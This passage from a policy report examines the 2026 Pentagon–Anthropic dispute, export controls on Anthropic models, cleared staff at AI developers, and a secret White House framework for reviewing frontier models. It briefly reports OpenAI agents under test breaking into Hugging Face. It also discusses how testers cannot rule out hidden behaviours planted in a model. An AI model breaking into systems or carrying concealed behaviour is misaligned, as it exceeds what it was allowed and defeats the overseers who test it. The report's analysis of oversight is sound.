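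In Washington, a majority of the judges read the 2018 law more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its motives. The lack of a remote off switch did not reassure the majority, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot use an old version forever. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at suppliers who deceive the government and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

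The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both decisions can stand. They are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. If the Pentagon had only wanted a supplier with different terms, it could have let its agreement with Anthropic lapse and bought from OpenAI. Instead, it banned every contractor from any business with Anthropic, which went far beyond that aim and supports Lin's account. But the Pentagon's original complaint still has some merit. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses.

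The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Lin's ruling leaves other agencies free to use Claude but does not require the Pentagon to buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth almost unlimited power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant a rehearing.

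### How hard Claude was to replace

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven, the Palantir system the military uses to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets, had moved "months ago". He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either.

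Sources gave the BBC a different account, saying that the military had used Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese news report. A former defense official told the BBC that such models are not "plug and play" and that removing one is painful. The Pentagon confirmed to the BBC in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, then said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Sankar has a reason to say so, because Palantir sells the system that had to change models.

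If the Iran work ran through Maven, Michael and the BBC's sources cannot both be right about it, and outsiders have no way to check. Even by Michael's account, the move took more than six months. If the BBC's sources are right, it took about seven and ran roughly a month past the early September deadline. The Pentagon replaced a deeply embedded model within a year, so it was not dependent on it indefinitely. But it spent those months using a product in wartime that it had formally called a threat to national security. Either officials thought the danger was smaller than they claimed, or they had no replacement for Claude ready, or both.

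The government also wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, during the dispute. Amodei discussed cooperation on it with senior White House officials on 17 April, and the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it around that time, according to news reports in the court record. Mythos was better at finding software flaws than anything else officials could buy, whereas they could drop an older Claude model once other models had caught up.

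### Who had leverage over whom

The $200 million ceiling is at most $100 million a year, which is small for a leading developer. The designation threatened far more revenue. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because contractors and other customers might leave too. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. The company made these estimates to win a court order, but the government did not rebut them.

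The dispute is therefore evidence against a simple account of capture. It also shows the limits of the government's power, since the threat of losing billions did not make Anthropic accept the two disputed uses. The Pentagon got what it wanted from other suppliers, which was possible because several companies now make models of similar quality.

Officials also used their leverage to demand freedom to use Claude as they wished, rather than information about it. In the ultimatum, they did not ask for Anthropic's training records, its internal safety tests or early notice of new abilities, which would make them less dependent on the company's account.

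The government's own legal argument raises doubts about how much it had learned. It told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behavior in advance without the Pentagon's knowledge. Yet the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. If those tests could not reliably find a hidden change in Claude, they could not reliably find one in ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok either. The government probably believed this part of its argument, because researchers do not know how to rule out every hidden behavior in a large model. After changing suppliers, it therefore had to trust several other companies instead of Anthropic.

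### The supplier clauses of the 2026 memorandum

Trump signed the 2026 memorandum while both lawsuits were under way, and three of its rules address problems the dispute had exposed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), quotes the main wording.

Agencies must adapt models from many suppliers. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their buying procedures so they could bring in advanced models quickly. This is the most useful of the three rules for reducing dependence. Officials with several models can give each the same secret task and compare the answers, which makes it easier to catch a company that exaggerates. But the agency has to keep the alternatives in working order, because a second model is of little help in an emergency if nobody has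 connected it to the document libraries.

The memorandum also calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to block, degrade or materially modify a system. Read literally, this would be hard for any developer to satisfy, since each new version modifies the old one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* softens the rule by adding "without prior approval". Under that wording, the company proposes a new version and officials decide whether to install it, much as the Pentagon already did with Claude. The clause's effectiveness depends on the tests officials use to decide whether to approve a version. The memorandum orders standard testing methods within the same 120 days, to be published "where appropriate".

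Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken its contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Crowell & Moring reads the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The word "repeatedly" suggests that one refusal in a negotiation would not be enough, but the guide quotes no test for when a pattern exists. A cautious supplier might therefore avoid raising objections that the clause was never meant to punish. The temporary waivers for testing and threat intelligence should make another dispute less likely to stop an agency from examining a company's models.

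### What sellers volunteer and buyers avoid asking

The same companies now supply the agencies and submit models to them for review. A company has good reason to disclose faults that its customer will notice anyway, such as slow answers or poor translations. It has less reason to mention a fault that rarely appears, especially one that might lead the NSA's director to label its next model a covered frontier model or delay a sale.

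Anthropic told its customer that Claude was not reliable enough for a particular use, which is the kind of information that supporters hope the channels will carry. Hegseth replied that other vendors "have never raised" such concerns. Perhaps their models were better suited to the work, or they had decided that it was safer to say nothing. After March, every supplier knew that objecting could have serious consequences. Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened to discourage open debate among the people who understand the technology best.

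The companies could still object in private, where officials would not feel publicly challenged. Lin found that the private negotiations had stayed respectful, and that the threats came after the disagreement reached the press. If she is right, a classified channel may allow more candor than a public one. But Congress and the public would not hear about the danger, and the company would have no outside support if officials ignored it.

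Buyers have reasons not to ask how well their suppliers are performing. After the Pentagon left Anthropic at such cost, Pentagon leaders had a stake in the replacements doing well. Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great". He may be right, but he was judging the result of a break he had helped bring about. He had also written the risk assessment of Anthropic while negotiating with the company, although Pentagon rules assigned that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

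A simple remedy would be for an agency to separate its buyers from its testers and let the testers report faults to someone with no stake in the purchase. The standard testing methods under the 2026 memorandum could require this, but outsiders will know whether they do only if the White House publishes them.

The agreements with the companies that replaced Anthropic are even harder to examine. The White House's fact sheet mentions the eight companies without naming them and gives no prices or usage terms. Anyone can now read which uses Anthropic prohibited, what its safety monitor recorded and how it negotiated with the government by email, but only because Anthropic sued and the government filed its records on the court's public docket.

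## Cleared staff inside AI companies

The person who carries secrets between a government agency and an AI developer is usually an employee of the developer who holds a security clearance. Supporters of this arrangement expect officials to learn a lot from cleared employees. But the developer pays their salaries and the government controls their access to classified information, so it is not obvious whom they serve.

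### What developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described their cleared staff without saying how many they have. The clearance rules suggest that the group is small, consisting of a few senior managers and the people who do the classified work.

Anthropic's head of public sector business told a court in March 2026 that its employees had undergone government clearance vetting. According to a TechCrunch report reposted by Powered by AI, he added that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared staff to build its models for classified networks. He was responding to the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's foreign employees made the company a security risk.

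In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised the Pentagon cleared staff in two other roles: engineers who would help officials use its models, and safety and alignment researchers who would be "in the loop". It did not define that phrase, which could mean that a researcher reviews every suspicious use or only attends an occasional meeting.

OpenAI presents these researchers as one of several safeguards against government uses such as mass domestic surveillance, along with safety filters that OpenAI runs itself. Anthropic had no comparable visibility into how Claude was used on military systems. Cleared staff may therefore make a developer less dependent on the government's account of how it uses a model, but they do less to help officials judge the developer. OpenAI's agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, so it does not place anyone with the NSA.

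Developers disclose even less about their security and policy teams. No developer appears to have said how many members of these teams could receive a classified warning.

### Recruits from the CIA and the FBI

Developers have also hired former intelligence agency staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarized a Financial Times investigation, published on 24 November, which reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and Anthropic from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

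The companies face real threats. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic warned investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. It also warned that foreign states could pressure employees after they join.

A former CIA officer who joins an AI developer needs a new sponsor and a task that requires classified information to regain access to it. They must still protect the secrets they learned before. These recruits mostly bring government contacts and knowledge of how spies work. An executive who can phone a former colleague may get a faster answer than one who goes through an official program, but outsiders cannot know that the call took place.

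Cleared staff may also make it harder for officials to hear from other employees. A team that looks for staff copying files or contacting people outside the company will sometimes catch a researcher who wants to warn the government about a model, as well as spies. Supporters of classified channels say such researchers could help officials check what a company tells them. Whether internal monitoring discourages them from coming forward depends on company rules, most of which are private.

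### Decisions that colleagues cannot examine

Suppose a government laboratory tests an unreleased model and finds that it can solve a classified problem in weapons design. The laboratory tells a cleared safety researcher at the developer, who recommends delaying the release by three months. When the company's chief scientist, a French citizen without a clearance, asks why, the researcher can say only that there is a good reason.

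The chief scientist can accept or overrule a cleared employee's secret finding, but can't examine the method and repeat the experiment, as scientists normally do with a surprising result. If the laboratory made a mistake, the people best able to find it may never see the evidence. A cleared employee could also exaggerate a secret finding to win an argument. The agency can reduce both problems by writing a version that uncleared staff may read, as the NNSA did with its list of nuclear indicators for Anthropic.

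The government can also take a clearance away. In April 2025 President Trump suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, pending a review. SentinelOne employed Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA who had publicly rejected Trump's claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The company said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. Krebs resigned a week after the suspension.

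An engineer whose job is to work with an agency can do little of that work without a clearance, and so has a reason to avoid offending officials as well as the employer. Managers have a similar reason if their company has only a handful of cleared people, because it could quickly lose its classified contacts.

### Researchers who cannot hold a clearance

Many of the people who build frontier models are not American. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS in 2024, earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

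These figures do not measure how many researchers are ineligible for a clearance. Some of CSET's 70 percent have become US citizens, and others are Americans who studied abroad. The conference figure covers researchers worldwide, many of whom have never worked for a developer. No company publishes the nationalities of its staff, though Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals.

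Citizenship is the main test for a clearance, but export controls treat green card holders as "US persons", as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explains. A Canadian engineer with a green card can therefore work on export-controlled technology but normally cannot read a Secret report about an attempt to steal it. A Canadian engineer on a work visa may need a license even to work on the technology.

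### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls. The directive from Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for all of them. It also barred its foreign employees from using the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the reported bypass and thought the software flaws it exposed were minor.

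According to New York Times reporting repeated by longform.social, Anthropic's staff first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and later that someone had discovered a major vulnerability. Engineers passed around news articles that gave conflicting reasons. Nobody needed a clearance to read the letter, but employees still had to change their work without seeing the grounds for it, much as they would have after a secret finding.

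Companies that work with defense technology already knew the part of the legal theory that treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick took two new steps by treating an AI model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to software was not an export.

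Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using the second power, but found no precedent for applying it to every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

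The Commerce Department had often sent private letters of this type, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warned that such one-off, private orders leave industry and the public unable to tell what danger the government is addressing.

The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, from the license requirement for Mythos 5 only. For the next four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally use Mythos 5, which the company offered to organizations defending critical infrastructure, but still needed a license for Fable 5, which it had sold to the public. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports,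 according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

The episode lasted 18 days, but officials can do the same to another model. The Information, as cited by Just Security, reported that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June 2026 order. Foreign researchers choosing where to work must now consider that they could lose the job because of a letter, for reasons unrelated to anything they did.

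### The case for wider vetting and the case against

The argument for checking more people starts with the risk of theft, because a spy on the staff may not need to break into anything. Developers say that foreign states are trying to place or recruit such spies. Aschenbrenner's plan to clear all research staff would exclude most foreigners. A narrower proposal in 2026 would have required clearances for cryptography work.

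Opponents of a nationality test reply that it would also exclude many honest people the United States needs. Just Security points out that China recruits leading AI researchers, including some with no ties to the country, and would welcome those American companies turned away. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions can slow the repair of software flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Both effects are plausible, but neither article measures how many researchers left or refused a job because of the June directive.

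Just Security proposes vetting without clearances. Defense contractors and chipmakers already use technology control plans, which are written procedures for deciding who may see controlled technology. The article would adapt them for developers and increase the checks with the harm a person could do:

| What the employee can do | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, as most staff do | Legal status and government lists of restricted people |
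| Query unreleased models, or test models for hacking or weapons risks | Travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries |
| Move raw model weights or switch off safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, guidelines like those for clearances, and continuous checks |

Developers would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Recording who opens which file can protect secrets at an ordinary company, but it would not capture these outputs.

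This is a better response to espionage than a ban. An American citizen with large debts may be easier to recruit than a foreign colleague with none, and checks that continue after hiring might catch an employee whom a foreign state starts to threaten. But nationality would still matter. Chinese nationals have no licensing exemption comparable to those for citizens of partner countries, and the separate rules for weapons technology set a policy of refusing them licenses. Just Security accepts that developers may have to keep some foreign employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model. Excluding them would leave fewer people to examine some of the most dangerous abilities.

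State law also complicates vetting. In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that commissions certain background reports must tell the candidate what it is investigating and provide a copy on request. An investigator looking for links to foreign intelligence would want to avoid both disclosures. The 2026 memorandum allows agencies to help companies with vetting, so an agency could keep the sensitive evidence and send the developer only a recommendation.

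That would spare the company some legal trouble, but a researcher could lose access to the models because of a report that neither the researcher nor the employer could read. Officials would also gain influence over who works on the most advanced models at a private company. A fair version would need a way to appeal to someone who can see the evidence, which the White House memorandum does not provide.

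### Bringing outside experts into government

Officials could instead clear outside experts to advise them. LawAI found that the government's fastest hiring methods usually take three to six months. If the expert then needed a Top Secret clearance with SCI access, the total wait would be at least nine months. Even an agency that handled hiring and clearance at the same time might wait a year.

Each hiring method excludes some useful people. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost with the lending institution, but not from for-profit companies. An agency can appoint a temporary expert or consultant from a company, but that person may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. Many AI researchers also own shares in their employers, and few will sell them for a few weeks of government service. LawAI adds that clearance standards on past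 drug use may deter or disqualify people, especially those from Silicon Valley.

The shortage of clearances also affects ordinary hiring. In September 2026, about 250 prospective CISA employees were waiting for clearance and could not yet start work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

LawAI's most ambitious remedy is a reserve corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits who would get clearances in advance, train together and join the government for short periods during a crisis. Since developers may not keep a pool of cleared employees in case they are needed, a government reserve is a more natural way to have such people ready.

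Trump adopted the general idea in the 2026 memorandum. It directed the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to "initiate efforts" within 120 days, by 3 October, on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of "non-governmental AI talent". A planning meeting would have been enough to meet that requirement. The memorandum does not specify the reserve's size or whether members may keep their shares in a developer.

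OPM has fewer people to build it with. The GAO found that the office lost 1,052 employees, or 35 percent of its staff, between the end of 2024 and March 2026. OPM has found candidates for technology jobs in general. In June, Kupor told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026) that 1,829 qualified people were available to hire. But few of them are likely to have trained or tested a frontier model.

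Tech Force, a two-year program that brings software engineers and data analysts into agencies, had placed about 500 engineers by mid-November (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). OpenAI and Meta are among its partners, and participants get an easier route into private-sector jobs afterwards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An engineer who hopes to join OpenAI in a year may be reluctant to write a report that embarrasses the company.

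### Experts who owe nothing to a developer

The people who might sit in a secure room with officials know different things, and different people can make them regret being frank.

| Expert | What they can add | Who could punish candor |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared employee of a developer | How the company trained an unreleased model and where it fails | The employer, or officials who control access |
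| Reservist on leave from a developer | Recent experience at the frontier, including at competitors they once worked for | The employer they will return to |
| Reservist from a university or nonprofit | A judgment on whether the company's claims fit other evidence | Officials, or a funder with its own interests |
| Permanent government tester | Results from the government's own tests | The tester's superiors |

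An independent expert is better placed than a company employee to tell officials that a developer is wrong. If a company reports that its safeguards stopped every attack in a test, a cleared university researcher can ask how hard the attackers tried and run the test again. The company's own employee may have the same doubts but has more to lose by voicing them. The government could borrow independent researchers from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. LawAI wants to extend the Act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. That would produce more experts, though fewer of them would be independent.

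However, outside experts' independence is of limited use without access to the companies' work. An outside researcher may not know that an unreleased model exists, let alone which training method made it dangerous. Only someone at the company can volunteer that information. Experts outside the frontier developers also fall behind quickly, because the companies have stopped publishing many of their best methods.

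Officials need cleared employees as witnesses and cleared independent experts to question them. If an agency can sponsor only a few new people this year, it should sponsor independent experts first, provided it can also give them access to the model. Developers already have a commercial reason to get their staff cleared, but a university has little reason to spend a year on paperwork for a crisis that may not happen.

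## What Congress, courts and the public can check

A cleared outside expert can tell officials that a developer is wrong, but most people who could correct a mistaken claim will never hear one made in secret. They depend on members of Congress, judges, inspectors general and whistleblowers to check such claims for them. In August 2026 the White House withheld even an unclassified set of rules, and ten weeks later nobody had managed to get it published.

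### The August 2026 framework

The June 2026 order gave officials until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. On 3 August an unnamed White House official said it was finished. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered frontier models are classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself, and the official did not claim that it was classified. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

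The White House can withhold an unclassified document by declining to hand it over, without the formal decision that classification requires. But a company employee who describes such a document to a reporter does not break the secrecy laws, which may be why much of the content reached the press within a day.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 4 August officials showed the framework to a larger group that also included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it. The companies that are supposed to follow the framework therefore work largely from memory, according to *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026).

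People briefed on the framework described its contents to reporters. The fullest accounts are Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

| Subject | What people remembered | What they could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What either phrase means |
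| Timing | Up to 30 days before release, with models as close to launch as possible | Whether anyone reviews the earlier versions that company staff already use |
| Reviewers | Various officials, not a single office | Who sees the model, and whom a developer should approach |
| Handling | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | How strict the limits on employees are |
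| Open-weight models | Excluded, with no restriction on open models after release | Whether a developer may submit one anyway |
| Early access | Reserved for "trusted partners" | Who qualifies, and whether foreign governments can |

Nolan takes the limit on employees' access to mean that a developer's own staff could not freely use a model while the government reviewed it. If that reading is right, the rule would address the loophole that lets companies use strong models internally without disclosing them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and one of the models involved was unreleased. But officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then the staff may have been using the model for months, so the limit would take effect late.

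The framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly any real-world incidents that their unreleased models cause. One of Axios' sources said the definition of a covered model amounts to telling companies that they will know one when they build it. Developers that cannot read the classified threshold have no other guidance on which models are covered.

At the same meeting where officials explained the position of open-weight developers, they said they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Some small developers would welcome staying outside the framework because they would have fewer obligations. Others told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington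 most, though a voluntary scheme could do little about them. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that companies cooperate to stay in the US government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

Companies outside the AI industry were confused as well. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status, which brings early access to the most advanced models, as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. The government has not named the partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives a hypothetical example in which officials grant the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a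 case, but if it happened, the refused party would have no list to consult and might never learn what its opponent had.

### The campaign to publish it

On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials a letter with nine questions about how the administration restricts AI models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked which officials decide, under what law, and how a company can offer evidence in its defense. They also asked how the government records model changes that it requests informally, which might otherwise go undocumented. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

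One of the five was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He has more access to classified information than almost anyone else in Congress, yet he signed a public letter asking who was in charge. He may have already known and wanted an answer he could discuss openly. If he didn't know, he had not been able to learn it through the committee's private channels.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. On 9 September, a coalition of 28 organizations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to President Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, released the letter (ARI, 2026). The coalition accepts that officials may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wants its standards, requirements, structure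 and operational details disclosed. It adds that Congress is considering its own rules for frontier models and cannot sensibly write them without reading the existing ones.

In August, officials told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, Semafor reported. On 6 October, two more Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the framework's text (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress listed what outsiders did not know about it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

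### What members of Congress can learn

Federal law requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. If the NSA used a commercial model to break into a foreign network, the law would clearly apply. It is less clear whether testing an American company's product under a voluntary program counts as an intelligence activity.

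Other committees each oversee only part of the subject. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons laboratories. The committees that handle science and commerce oversee CAISI, and the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees oversee export controls. If CAISI thought a model fairly harmless, the NSA thought it dangerous and the Commerce Department restricted it, three sets of lawmakers could each hear one part of this, and only some of them would have staff cleared to compare the parts.

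For the most sensitive covert actions, the President may tell only eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. Presidents have sometimes kept other secrets within a similarly small group. In 2003 the Bush administration briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a secret NSA surveillance program. He wrote to the vice president that he could not fully evaluate the program because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. A senator briefed on an unreleased AI model under the same terms would have much the same difficulty, so including someone who can judge the technical claims matters more than briefing more people.

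Members of Congress need no clearance, because they hold elected office, but their aides do. House practice has generally limited each member's personal office to two cleared aides and denied those aides access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Since 2021, each senator has been able to have one personal aide with SCI access. Committees have more cleared staff, but these are mainly lawyers and policy specialists, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Few aides on the relevant committees are likely to have both the necessary clearance and experience training large models.

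A briefing can also restrict what members do afterwards. A senator who learns in a secure room that a developer's claim is doubtful cannot easily say so in public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but colleagues can punish them and agencies can become less forthcoming. Party control also matters, because no one has to answer the minority party's letters, and in most committees only the majority can issue a subpoena.

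### Records requests and lawsuits

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the law has nine exemptions. Four of them matter most here:

- properly classified information
- information that another law protects, including a 1959 statute that lets the NSA withhold nearly anything about its activities
- confidential business information that an agency obtained from a company
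- internal government discussions.

A Freedom of Information Act request for the results of a classified test would probably fail under the first exemption, which covers classified information. Even if the agency removed the classified parts, a company could still argue that the rest revealed confidential facts about its product.

The framework should be easier to obtain. It is unclassified, officials wrote it themselves, and they have shown it to outside companies, so it is hard to describe as an internal discussion. Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for access. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the group is not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold. The group sued two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, but not the NSA, which could have relied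 on its own statute.

Delay is the larger difficulty. Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond to a request, and many take much longer, while developers release new models every few weeks or months. Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing, which an agency must grant or refuse within ten days, and sued when it got no response. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asks the court to order expedited processing. If the court grants the motion, the agencies will have to process the requests sooner, but they can still claim exemptions.

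Companies can also challenge the government's actions in court. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system for models, because no statute authorizes one. A voluntary scheme is harder to contest, because if a developer delays a release at officials' request, there is no order for a judge to strike down. Outsiders face another obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that lawyers and journalists could not sue over a secret surveillance program without showing that it would affect them. A start-up that suspected officials of favoring its larger rivals might have the same trouble proving it.

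If a case does go ahead, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over a military plane crash. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report because the plane had carried secret equipment, and the justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it revealed little about the equipment but described serious maintenance failures.

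The privilege can also leave a contractor's dispute unresolved. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a stealth aircraft and accused its builders of default. The companies answered that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court held that no court could try that defense without exposing secrets, and left both sides roughly where they were. A developer that contested the result of a classified evaluation might also fail to get a ruling. Anthropic did better against the Pentagon in its San Francisco case, partly because the argument concerned contract terms and emails that a judge could discuss openly.

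### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general investigate their own federal agencies. Those at the NSA and the Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments can read classified files, question officials and report to Congress. They could establish whether the NSA followed its own procedures when it tested a model, or whether an official held shares in the company that made it. The White House offices involved in the framework have no inspector general. Inspectors general at other agencies have been less secure in their jobs since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. They would also have little reason to look into a developer's mistaken forecast, because it is not waste, fraud or abuse.

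A whistleblower might know that a claim was false, but what a cleared employee of a developer may lawfully do about it depends on the kind of information involved.

| What the employee wants to report | Lawful routes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Classified evidence of serious wrongdoing in an intelligence program that the company works on | The inspector general for the agency or for the intelligence agencies as a whole; then the intelligence committees, following the inspector general's directions on security | Does not cover disagreements over policy |
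| Wrongdoing on a Pentagon contract | An inspector general, a member of Congress, the GAO or certain others | Classified parts may go only to cleared people, through approved channels |
| Unclassified evidence that a model is dangerous | Managers or government authorities; California law protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks | Protection varies by state and by the employee's job |
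| Classified information of any kind, to a journalist | None | Possible prosecution and loss of the clearance |

The secrecy agreement that cleared people sign preserves their right to approach inspectors general and Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to give AI employees nationwide protection if they report dangers or lawbreaking.

These laws suit someone who has seen a crime or a hazard. They help less when an executive has sincerely told officials something that the company's researchers think is wrong. Those researchers may not know the meeting took place. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* complains that most staff at the developers have no clearance, so they cannot learn how the government's classified process works. The researchers who could contradict the executive may have no lawful occasion to talk to the officials who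 were at the meeting.

### A forecast made in a secure room

In the earlier example, a chief executive tells cleared officials that the company will have a system able to automate AI research within a year. Suppose the executive shows them a chart of internal test results, and an intelligence officer adds a Secret report about a Chinese company with the same goal. Developers already speak to lawmakers in private. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors in March 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

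Only the company can decide whether the public hears the forecast. The forecast is still the company's own information, so the executive may repeat it on television the next day. The officials' memo of the meeting is classified because it mentions the Chinese company, and a separate law makes it a crime for them to disclose confidential business information belonging to the executive's company.

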